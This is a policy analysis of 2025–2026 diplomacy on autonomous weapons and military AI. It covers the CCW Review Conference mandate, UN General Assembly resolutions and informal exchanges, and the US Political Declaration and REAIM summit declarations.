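The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, wanted more. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft's definition and its four paragraphs of prohibitions. The ICRC also proposed two additions:

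- **A ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.** An autonomous weapon could attack a tank with its crew inside, but could not hunt soldiers on foot.
- **A limit to "military objectives by nature".** These are things such as tanks, warships and missile launchers, which are military whatever anyone does with them. A bridge or a van becomes a lawful target only when an enemy uses it for military purposes, and under this rule a person would have to make that judgement.

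The second rule is easier to program than the laws of war as a whole, because software can recognise a tank by its shape but cannot easily determine why a van is parked outside a house.

The September report did not go that far. Løvold (2026) writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that in the last week of talks, US and Russian delegates deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but one person familiar with the talks gave *The Washington Post* a similar account, describing "death by a thousand paper cuts". Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), says the report understates the progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

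### China's narrow ban

China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, when it called for a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. In a position paper that year it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
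4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and extend their own abilities beyond what humans expect.

In 2022 China used the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It set them apart from "acceptable" ones, which humans can suspend at any time and use in line with the laws of war.

If a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban, few armies would ever want one. The third feature alone excludes any drone with a working off switch, and a weapon with the fourth is already illegal. Three imaginary drones show how far this ban is from the ICRC's:

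| Drone | Covered by the September 2026 definition? | Banned under China's five features? | Banned under the ICRC's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and attacks tanks; the operator can recall it | Yes | No | No, but restricted |
| Finds and attacks soldiers on foot; the operator can recall it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks anyone it meets, changes its own behaviour, and nobody can recall it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

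China joined the consensus on the September definition, which is much wider than its own list, but that does not mean it has accepted a wider ban. A definition only determines which weapons the rules are about, and China could agree that all three drones are autonomous weapons while insisting that only the third is unacceptable. Because it favours a ban that would barely restrict its forces, it can support negotiations at little risk.

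### What states wanted from the Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November had to decide what would follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the most ambitious plan, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They left the protocol's prohibitions open to avoid arguing about them before the talks began.

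On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the issue, proposed a slower version of the seven states' plan. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, it called for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. This gave the negotiators five more days in total and an extra year to win over the opponents.

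France and Germany had moved towards such rules. In 2017 they proposed only a political declaration, but by 2022 they and several other European states favoured a "two-tier" approach, which would outlaw weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate the rest. Britain has been more cautious. It has long held that existing law is enough, and in 2023 it joined the United States and other allies in proposing draft articles based on that law.

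The United States preferred non-binding norms to a treaty, according to the legal news service Jurist. Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both countries had just voted against a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations, along with Belarus, North Korea and Israel, while 163 states voted for it.

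By the middle of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the same 98 more carefully, as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. The difference matters because a government open to talks may still want a treaty with little substance, as China's position illustrates.

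### Russia and the observers

The conference nearly stalled over who could speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The week before the conference, at two annual meetings on mines and unexploded munitions, Russia refused to approve the agenda unless observers spoke only in a single slot at the end of the day, and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken these terms, the whole slot would end. Both meetings closed without an agenda (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

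Ireland, which then held the EU presidency, said this would give Russia "a prospective veto" over observers' statements. Germany objected that one delegation would take over the powers of the conference president. Britain said that giving observers a slot at the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States also objected, although it sided with Russia against a treaty.

Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference on the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had also objected to the expert group's agenda in March 2022, in the second week of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the delegations had to meet informally. Many UN bodies can settle such disputes by a vote, but CCW states take even procedural decisions by consensus. A dispute about Ukraine could therefore delay the start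 of talks on autonomous weapons.

### The last night

The substantive talks went ahead, largely behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of how the mandate changed as delegates edited it on a shared screen.

| When | What the draft told the expert group to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October (Peru's draft) | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
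| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
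| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the supporters had already given up the promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The session ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*.

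Under the consensus rule, a state that would be content with no result can wait while states that want one make offers as the deadline approaches. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Whether or not this was true, it was a strong bargaining position, because other states cannot use concessions to persuade a diplomat who lacks the authority to agree.

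The majority could have refused the final text. Stop Killer Robots had told it in advance to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". But the expert group would then have had no mandate for 2027, and Russia and the United States would have lost nothing they wanted. Threatening to walk out would have given the majority leverage only if it had another forum to negotiate in and the two powers cared whether it moved there.

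Accounts of the night differ over who was to blame. *The Guardian*, in Bot Mutiny's summary, points to Russian objections. Løvold holds both powers responsible, though the specific objections he describes from the last hours are Russian. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss broadcaster swissinfo, which names the United States among those opposed to a mandate for a binding ban. The consensus rule makes it hard for outsiders to settle who was responsible, because a state that shares Russia's objection can stay quiet while Russia makes it. None of these accounts singles out China as having blocked the mandate.

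### An instrument without a legal form

The group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called this "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

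The ICRC regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The two sides are comparing the outcome with different earlier texts. The Swiss view has some merit when the comparison is with the mandates of 2021 and 2023, because the parties first asked the group for possible measures, then for elements of an instrument, and now for an instrument. But the critics are right that the outcome is weaker than Peru's draft of four weeks earlier, since the protocol, the negotiations and the prohibitions were all dropped. Neither side is neutral, as Switzerland was defending a conference that its own ambassador had led, and the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots campaign for a treaty.

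Leaving the legal form open kept the United States and Russia in the talks. It also lets delegations debate the instrument's content before its legal status. That approach had already worked once, when the 2023 mandate, which did not prejudge the instrument's nature, led to a definition that all three great powers accepted.

Opponents of a binding protocol would have several chances to veto it. Adopting one in 2028 would need consensus on its text, on the recommendation to make it binding, and on its adoption by the parties. A state can accept strong wording early on, knowing that it can still insist on a non-binding form at the end. Supporters of a treaty may weaken a paragraph to make it acceptable as binding law and still fail to get a treaty.

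Drafters will also have to choose between "must" and "should" without knowing what kind of document they are writing. Because the final wording dropped "prohibitions and restrictions", states that oppose limits can argue that the instrument need not contain any.

Russia and the United States had reasons to fight hard against a CCW protocol, even though it would bind only the states that chose to join it. Critics could still judge them by its standard, and many US allies would probably join, which could complicate joint operations. Vetoing a protocol in Geneva spares both countries the awkwardness of staying outside a treaty that the CCW's own members had adopted.

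### Are the great powers worth waiting for?

Defenders of the CCW usually argue that a treaty on autonomous weapons means little without the states that build them. Their best evidence is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the CCW's members adopted by consensus. The United States, Russia and China all joined it, and no army is known to have used lasers built to blind people since.

The ban on blinding lasers is not an easy precedent to apply to autonomous weapons, because armies had much less to lose by giving up the lasers. The consensus rule brings the great powers into the talks, which helps when they are undecided or nearly willing, but if they are opposed, it also lets them block an agreement that other states want.

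The CCW's members last adopted a protocol in 2003, on clearing unexploded munitions. In an article that Løvold quotes, Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus began as an aspiration and has become a condition for doing anything at all. She adds that this invites exploitation, because any state can gain leverage by withholding its agreement. The dispute over observers fits her description.

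There is also no public sign that twelve years of talks have held back any army. In October 2026, Løvold cited reports of civilian deaths linked to the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread, according to ABC News. If they are right, there is still some time to set rules before armies depend on such drones, but the new mandate will use up two years of it. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven states behind the one-year plan, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

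The talks have still produced a definition that Washington, Moscow and Beijing all accept, which a smaller group could not have done. Even though it is loose, it gives later negotiators a common vocabulary. The three governments also have to explain their positions in front of states that disagree with them. These benefits justify the twenty or thirty days of meetings a year.

The harm is greater if other governments put off their own plans until 2028, which the CCW does not require. They can attend the Geneva sessions while negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged on the eve of the conference. Her models were the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which like-minded states made outside the CCW. The great powers would probably not join such a treaty at first, but if it existed by 2028, Russia and the United States could no longer assume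 that blocking a protocol in Geneva would prevent a treaty.

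## The UN General Assembly's talks on military AI

Russia and the United States cannot prevent talks in the UN General Assembly by voting against them. In December 2025 both opposed a resolution to hold the first UN meetings on military AI as a whole. It passed with 167 votes in favour, and the meetings took place in Geneva six months later. Many states now want a permanent forum, but the United States did not attend the meetings and Russia wants a veto over any future ones.

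### What a majority can decide

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the Assembly, and a simple majority decides most questions. Proposals on disarmament go first to the First Committee, which includes every member. It votes in October and November, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December.

The Assembly's resolutions on disarmament do not bind states that oppose them, but the majority controls what the UN itself does. It can ask the secretary-general for a report, call a meeting, or set up an open-ended working group, which any member state may join. It can also open treaty negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

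Great powers can still stay out of such treaties. Russia never signed the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it, though China joined in 2020. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states also negotiated under an Assembly mandate.

Majority voting also changes the bargaining. At the CCW Review Conference, supporters of a treaty had to accept a vague mandate or get none, whereas in the Assembly they could have voted for the mandate they wanted. Opponents who mind being left out have a reason to help shape a text in the Assembly, because they cannot block it.

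### Resolutions and votes

The Netherlands and South Korea brought military AI to the Assembly in 2024. Their first resolution, 79/239, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). The United States voted for it. In 2025, António Guterres published the first report by a secretary-general on the subject.

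The second resolution, 80/58, provided for three days of "informal exchanges" in 2026. States, international organisations, the ICRC, academics, campaigners and companies could take part. The only required output was a "factual summary" by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

Even agreeing to three days of talks took some negotiating, which Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, describes in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Several delegations asked what they were agreeing to, and somebody suggested a series of webinars. Some wanted confirmation that the meetings would not prejudge their national positions. In the last days before the vote, several delegations told the major powers that three days was a modest request.

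Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, along with Burundi, Israel and North Korea. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Washington had voted yes a year earlier, but the new text added the meetings, and Donald Trump had since returned to office. The change of president probably mattered more, since the delegation objected to where the talks might lead rather than to anything the meetings themselves could do.

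Austria has sponsored a separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The CCW talks deal mainly with the laws of war, so many states welcomed the chance to discuss police use of autonomous weapons and the danger of armed groups acquiring them, according to Bruun and colleagues. Some also preferred the Assembly because every UN member has a mission in New York, but not all have one in Geneva. Most states still regarded the CCW as the best forum for the time being.

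Austria's 2025 resolution urged the CCW states to finish their work but created no new process. In October 2026 the First Committee called for negotiations.

| Resolution | First Committee, November 2025 | Full Assembly, December 2025 | First Committee, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (Netherlands and South Korea) | 166 to 5, 5 abstaining | 167 to 5, 5 abstaining | 171 in favour |
| Autonomous weapons (Austria) | 156 to 5, 8 abstaining | 164 to 6, 7 abstaining | 163 in favour |

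Majorities of this size are partly due to how little the resolutions require of states. A more pointed resolution on human control over nuclear command systems passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. United Nations records list Britain and France among the nine. In November 2026, another Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in civilian AI by a narrower margin, 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, after the European Union joined the United States in objecting, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 171 votes for the military AI resolution therefore do not mean that 171 states would support limits on military AI.

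### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges ran from 15 to 17 June 2026. The programme in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists speakers from the ICRC, Microsoft, Kenya's defence ministry, the Turkish defence company HAVELSAN and the Indian drone maker ideaForge. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing was to speak on terminology, and Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy on current trends.

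Several sessions covered the life cycle of a military AI system, from design and testing to use and retirement. Others dealt with definitions, and their first question for discussion was "What is the 'military domain'?" The answer affects which systems any future rules would cover. For example, an army may schedule lorry repairs with the same program that a haulage company uses.

Many participants warned that AI leaves commanders less time to think and could lead to unintended escalation and civilian deaths, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Their proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful, but they reached no consensus on any of these proposals, and Russia firmly opposed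 binding measures.

The programme allotted only one hour to proposals for new rules and confidence-building measures, and two hours to next steps. In Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), Vestner and Cleobury likewise report that the meeting centred on which process to choose. Most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Several said it should keep to specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or how to design responsible systems.

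Timing made this harder because the First Committee would vote in October, but the CCW states would not decide the future of their own talks until November. Many governments wanted to know that result before committing to anything new, but waiting for it risked a year's delay.

On 30 October the First Committee adopted the third Dutch and South Korean resolution. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to an article on the South Korean government's website, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). The phrase suggests something between another informal exchange and a working group, which would be a sensible compromise for sponsors who did not yet know what the CCW would do. Three weeks later the CCW states gave their expert group two more years, so any new UN body will have to work alongside it.

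### What Washington, Moscow and Beijing want

The United States has argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. Earlier in 2026, it gave similar reasons for opposing a discussion of emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission. The commission is open to all UN members and works by consensus, so it could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

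The sovereignty argument is a weak objection to the June exchanges, because they could produce only a summary and no Assembly vote can oblige the Pentagon to change a targeting program. The argument is stronger as a prediction about where such talks could lead. The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, also began with a modest resolution. That resolution, passed in 2006, asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, and only the United States voted against it.

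The US refusal is not total, however. In June the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which in October announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. Its funders include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). Washington may find a research institute's forum easier to tolerate because it cannot adopt resolutions.

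Russia attended the exchanges and submitted a working paper. It said it did not object to a multilateral dialogue if the talks worked by consensus, included everyone and engaged all the big powers. Taken literally, the last condition would let the United States end the talks by not taking part. Russia also called the REAIM summits, to which it had not been invited, "destructive".

Russia preferred the Disarmament Commission as a forum, where it saw a chance of agreeing practical guiding principles. Vestner and Cleobury suspect Russia of some mischief, because the United States had just kept the commission from meeting formally and would probably oppose this plan too. Russia surely favoured the commission mainly because it could veto decisions there. Other delegations may have had better motives. Ong writes that some had suggested the commission during the 2025 negotiations as a way to use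 an existing forum.

China voted for the 2025 resolution, came to Geneva and supported a new UN process. It also used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. China risks little by supporting these talks, since a broad discussion of military AI does not single out any weapon for restriction. It was more cautious about Austria's resolution, which dealt with weapons that Chinese forces might want, and abstained. Vestner and Cleobury also expect China to be wary of anything that would quickly limit its military advantages.

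### One universal forum

Vestner and Cleobury argue for bringing the scattered talks together under the Assembly. The CCW does not include every state and deals only with autonomous weapons. REAIM covers military AI more broadly but excludes Russia, and the United States has suspended work on its own political declaration. They fear that governments will lose focus and momentum with so many separate efforts. They think the most realistic remedy is an open-ended working group with a few specific tasks.

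Another argument for such a group is that the CCW talks were never meant to cover decision-support systems like Maven, and no UN body open to every state has a standing mandate to discuss them.

The division of labour would not be clear, though, because the CCW group's new definition covers components "operating together", which might include some targeting software. Both bodies could then spend time on the same systems, and a government that wanted to avoid discussing them could tell each body that the other should handle them.

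Diplomats are also tired. The UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and Vestner and Cleobury concede that states of every size struggle to keep up. A single forum would save work only if it replaced some of the others, and so far none is closing. The CCW group will meet until 2028, and Kenya plans to host another REAIM summit in April 2027, so a working group would add to diplomats' work for the next two years.

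The absence of the United States is a more serious problem. Klare gives Maven as an example of the systems that the June meeting was about, but the United States, which had used it in Iran, was not there to answer questions. Vestner and Cleobury think it almost certain that the Trump administration would not engage directly with any UN process on military AI. They argue that a process is still universal if every state can join, even if some do not, and that the United States could join later. This is a fair test of whether a forum is open, but it does not show that talks without the leading military power could change how wars are fought.

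They suggest that a promise to decide everything by consensus might attract both Washington and Moscow. The arrangement would still differ from the CCW, where a single state can block both the group's conclusions and its next mandate. A working group of the Assembly could need consensus for its conclusions but only a majority vote to exist, so an opponent could keep conclusions out of its reports for years but could not shut it down.

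Ong doubts that the UN is the right place for these talks. Its disarmament bodies have traditionally sought to restrict weapons, which does not appeal to defence ministries that want to adopt AI quickly. She would involve defence officials as well as diplomats and lawyers, and thinks that large defence conferences might achieve more. Her example is the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, where in 2026 a group of countries launched an initiative to develop principles for protecting undersea infrastructure. She is right that people who have tested targeting systems should take part in the talks. But the cooperation she describes is mainly between like-minded defence ministries, which have the least need to reassure one another.

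### What a group on confidence-building could produce

The best precedent is the UN's work on cyber security, which also concerns software that states hide and civilians use. In 2018 the Assembly set up an open-ended working group that Russia had proposed. The United States voted against creating it, but American diplomats took part. A second group, also created over US opposition, began work in 2021. According to a UN transcript, its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, told the First Committee that the group had held 11 substantive sessions and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025.

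Its most concrete product is a directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government can name a diplomat and a technical specialist for others to contact about a worrying cyber incident. If hackers shut down a hospital network in one country through servers in another, the first government's specialist can ask the second's to trace or disconnect the servers, while the diplomats find out whether the second government knew about the attack. More than a hundred states have joined. UNODA runs the directory and sends test messages to see who replies.

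The directory does not limit what any state's hackers may do, and the contacts it lists can lie. In February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. The United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia. The UN group continued to meet throughout the war, with no visible effect on either side's cyber operations.

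A similar group on military AI could plausibly produce three things:

- **A directory of defence contacts.** If a drone crossed a border because of a software fault, its owner could tell the neighbour's defence ministry before anyone took it for an attack.
- **A standard accident notice.** It would state what malfunctioned, where, and whether the owner could still control it. Both governments would have agreed on the terms beforehand.
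- **A collection of national policies.** Each state would publish how it tests military AI and who may approve a target.

These measures would reveal few secrets, so they avoid the main obstacle to inspecting targeting software. States could check whether a contact answers by sending a test message, and anyone can see whether a policy has been published. But outsiders could not tell whether an army followed its policy in a war, or whether an incident it called a malfunction had been deliberate.

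Contacts for military AI would work in defence ministries, which usually keep accidents secret, so sharing information would be harder for them than for contacts in cyber security. Many of the specialists who handle hacking incidents are civilians who already share technical details across borders to protect banks and hospitals. A general directory might also be too slow for two forces in close contact, which would do better with a direct line between their commands.

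A directory would also not help relations between states that stayed out of it. If the United States did not join, the directory could not help explain an encounter between American and Chinese drones near Taiwan. It might still help other rivals, such as India and Pakistan, if both joined.

In the cyber talks, the directory opened nearly three and a half years after the vote that created the second group. At that pace, a military AI group created in December 2027 would open its directory in the spring of 2031. The group could move faster by copying the cyber directory, which UNODA already knows how to run.

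## The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Two attempts to set rules for military AI outside the UN began in The Hague in February 2023. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States launched its own declaration. Both efforts relied on coalitions of like-minded states and involved only political commitments. By February 2026 the United States had stopped work on its declaration, and both it and China had declined to sign the latest REAIM document.

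### What the Political Declaration requires

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* sets out ten measures that endorsing states promise to implement. Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles on its own. Under the Declaration, it should:

1. check, for instance through a legal review, that it will use the drone in line with the laws of war;
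2. define the drone's purpose, such as attacking vehicles on open ground;
3. test the drone rigorously for that purpose throughout its service life, and make sure that any self-learning software has not weakened critical safety features;
4. have senior officials oversee the programme;
5. train operators in what the drone can and cannot do, and in the risk of automation bias;
6. build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch the drone off when it behaves unexpectedly.

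No measure in the Declaration prohibits a weapon or requires a person to approve each target. It mentions an off switch only as an example of a safeguard, so a missile that nobody can recall might comply by other means. The Declaration is closer to a manual of good practice than to arms control. A careful army would follow most of it anyway, since a faulty drone may hit the army's own troops.

Other governments have almost no means of checking compliance with the Political Declaration. It says a military AI system's design records should be open to audit, but only by the state's own defence staff. Endorsing states also promised to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

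The first version also covered AI in nuclear command and control. Few states endorsed it, and Bruun and colleagues report that some thought the nuclear provision treated the weapons themselves as legitimate. The United States removed the provision and relaunched the Declaration in November 2023. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the endorsers. By the end of 2024 there were 58. The United States had gained signatures by giving up the provision on nuclear command, the use of AI on which rivals are most likely to agree. But the provision would have applied to few nuclear powers, because Russia and China endorsed neither version.

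On 19 and 20 March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met near Washington to plan how to carry out the measures, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes the three working groups they formed. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered testing, well-defined uses and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, which covered training and documentation, and Austria led the one on oversight, which included legal reviews. The groups were to collect views for a year before a second plenary.

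Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, whose staff demonstrated an online toolkit for officials who manage AI projects. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department's head of arms control, defended meeting in private and without campaigners, saying that governments could then discuss the problems they were having. This argument is reasonable for technical work, because officials are more likely to admit that a test failed when no journalist is present. However, secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the work achieved anything.

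### Why Washington stopped

The second plenary never took place. The Trump administration paused all work on the Declaration when it took office in 2025 (Harjani, 2026, *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*). It does not appear to have announced the decision or given a reason.

The United States came closest to officially explaining the Declaration's suspension in its *Explanation of vote* against the 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI. The US delegation rejected any UN control over AI but said that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The Declaration was such engagement, so the objection to the UN cannot explain its suspension. Disagreement with the content is not a convincing reason either. The plenary's agenda had drawn on ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted during Trump's first term, and the delegation cited these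 principles as proof that the United States sets the "gold standard" for military AI.

A likelier reason is that the administration saw little value in international norms of any sort. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which would replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and allow "any lawful use" of AI. The new National Defense Strategy called the rules-based international order a "cloud-castle" abstraction. President Biden's officials had launched the Declaration, which may also have counted against it. Because Washington paused work on the Declaration without renouncing it, a later president could presumably resume that work.

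### From The Hague to A Coruña

REAIM grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that asked the government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). At the first summit, about 60 states, including the United States and China, instead endorsed a Call to Action in which they promised safeguards, human oversight and the exchange of good practices. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* calls it modest and notes that it contained no legal commitments.

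South Korea, which had co-hosted the first summit in The Hague, held the second in Seoul in September 2024. The summit's Blueprint for Action, which appears in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has twenty points. The endorsing states recognised that decision-support systems deserve attention as well as weapons. They also backed national strategies, legal reviews, rigorous testing and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They added that these measures should not "hamper" research and innovation in military AI, which reassured defence ministries but also confirmed that the Blueprint did not limit forces.

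The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of about five months. The Pathways to Action, the outcome document published by REAIM (2026), is more practical than its predecessors. It recommends that armed forces:

- test each system for particular uses, and record which uses it has passed;
- give operators a structured period of training before they use it in operations;
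- keep audit trails and report incidents, so that investigators can later establish who decided what;
- name a senior official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer, to coordinate the work.

The text states that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". A single click in Maven could satisfy that, because the text sets no minimum time for looking at a target.

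The Pathways also contain confidence-building measures. States could exchange their methods for legal reviews, run table-top exercises together, visit each other's facilities and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. The drafters hedged these measures heavily. For example, a state need only explore "opportunities for visits" where these are feasible and consistent with national security.

The drafters drew partly on *Responsible by Design*, a September 2025 report by the Global Commission on REAIM, an independent group of experts with a two-year mandate from the Dutch government. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, finds only two of the report's five core recommendations in the Pathways. States accepted that military AI should follow law and ethics, and that national policies should keep humans responsible for it. They left out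 a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a central network of experts. Each government can carry out the two accepted recommendations domestically, while the other three would have cost money or created an obligation to other countries.

| Document | Endorsers at launch | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023) | About 60 | No later count | Endorsed | Endorsed |
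| Political Declaration (revised version, November 2023) | 45 | 58 | Sponsored it | Stayed out |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) | 61 | 63 | Endorsed | Stayed out |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, February 2026) | 35 | 45 | Stayed out | Stayed out |

### Why fewer states signed in A Coruña

In Seoul, 96 countries attended and 61 had signed by the close, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). In A Coruña, 85 attended and 35 signed, so the share that signed fell from 64 to 41 per cent. Ten more states have since joined the A Coruña declaration, according to the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Including later endorsements, the number of endorsers fell from 63 to 45, or by a little over a quarter.

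Delegates mostly blamed the quarrel between the United States and Europe. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that several said uncertainty about future transatlantic ties had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn argue similarly in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their standing with the United States avoid statements it might oppose.

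The pattern of signatures gives this some support. Spain's list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. Apart from the United States, the missing members are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. According to Bruun and colleagues, all of these except Montenegro had co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution on military AI two months earlier, even though the United States opposed it, so these six evidently did not object to the subject. In the weeks between, as RSIS notes, fears had grown that the United States might annex Greenland. Poland and the Baltic states rely on American protection against Russia and had good reason not to irritate Washington then. This evidence is circumstantial, since some ministries may simply have been slow to sign.

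The document also called for more concrete policies, and Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing them. The Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). A government may want every army to accept restraints but fear being the only one that keeps them. That fear seems excessive for a text as heavily hedged as the Pathways, though a defence ministry may worry more about what the next text will contain.

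RSIS adds that the delay cost REAIM some momentum. It rejects the idea that the General Assembly's talks drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored both. But other governments could still prefer the UN, even if the sponsors saw the two forums as complementary. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that many expressed this preference in the consultations before the summit.

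### The three great powers

China signed the general 2023 text but not the Blueprint. According to Just Security, it objected mainly to the Blueprint's provision on nuclear weapons, which called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That broad wording could extend to software that processes warning data. Later in 2024, China accepted a narrower principle in its understanding with the United States.

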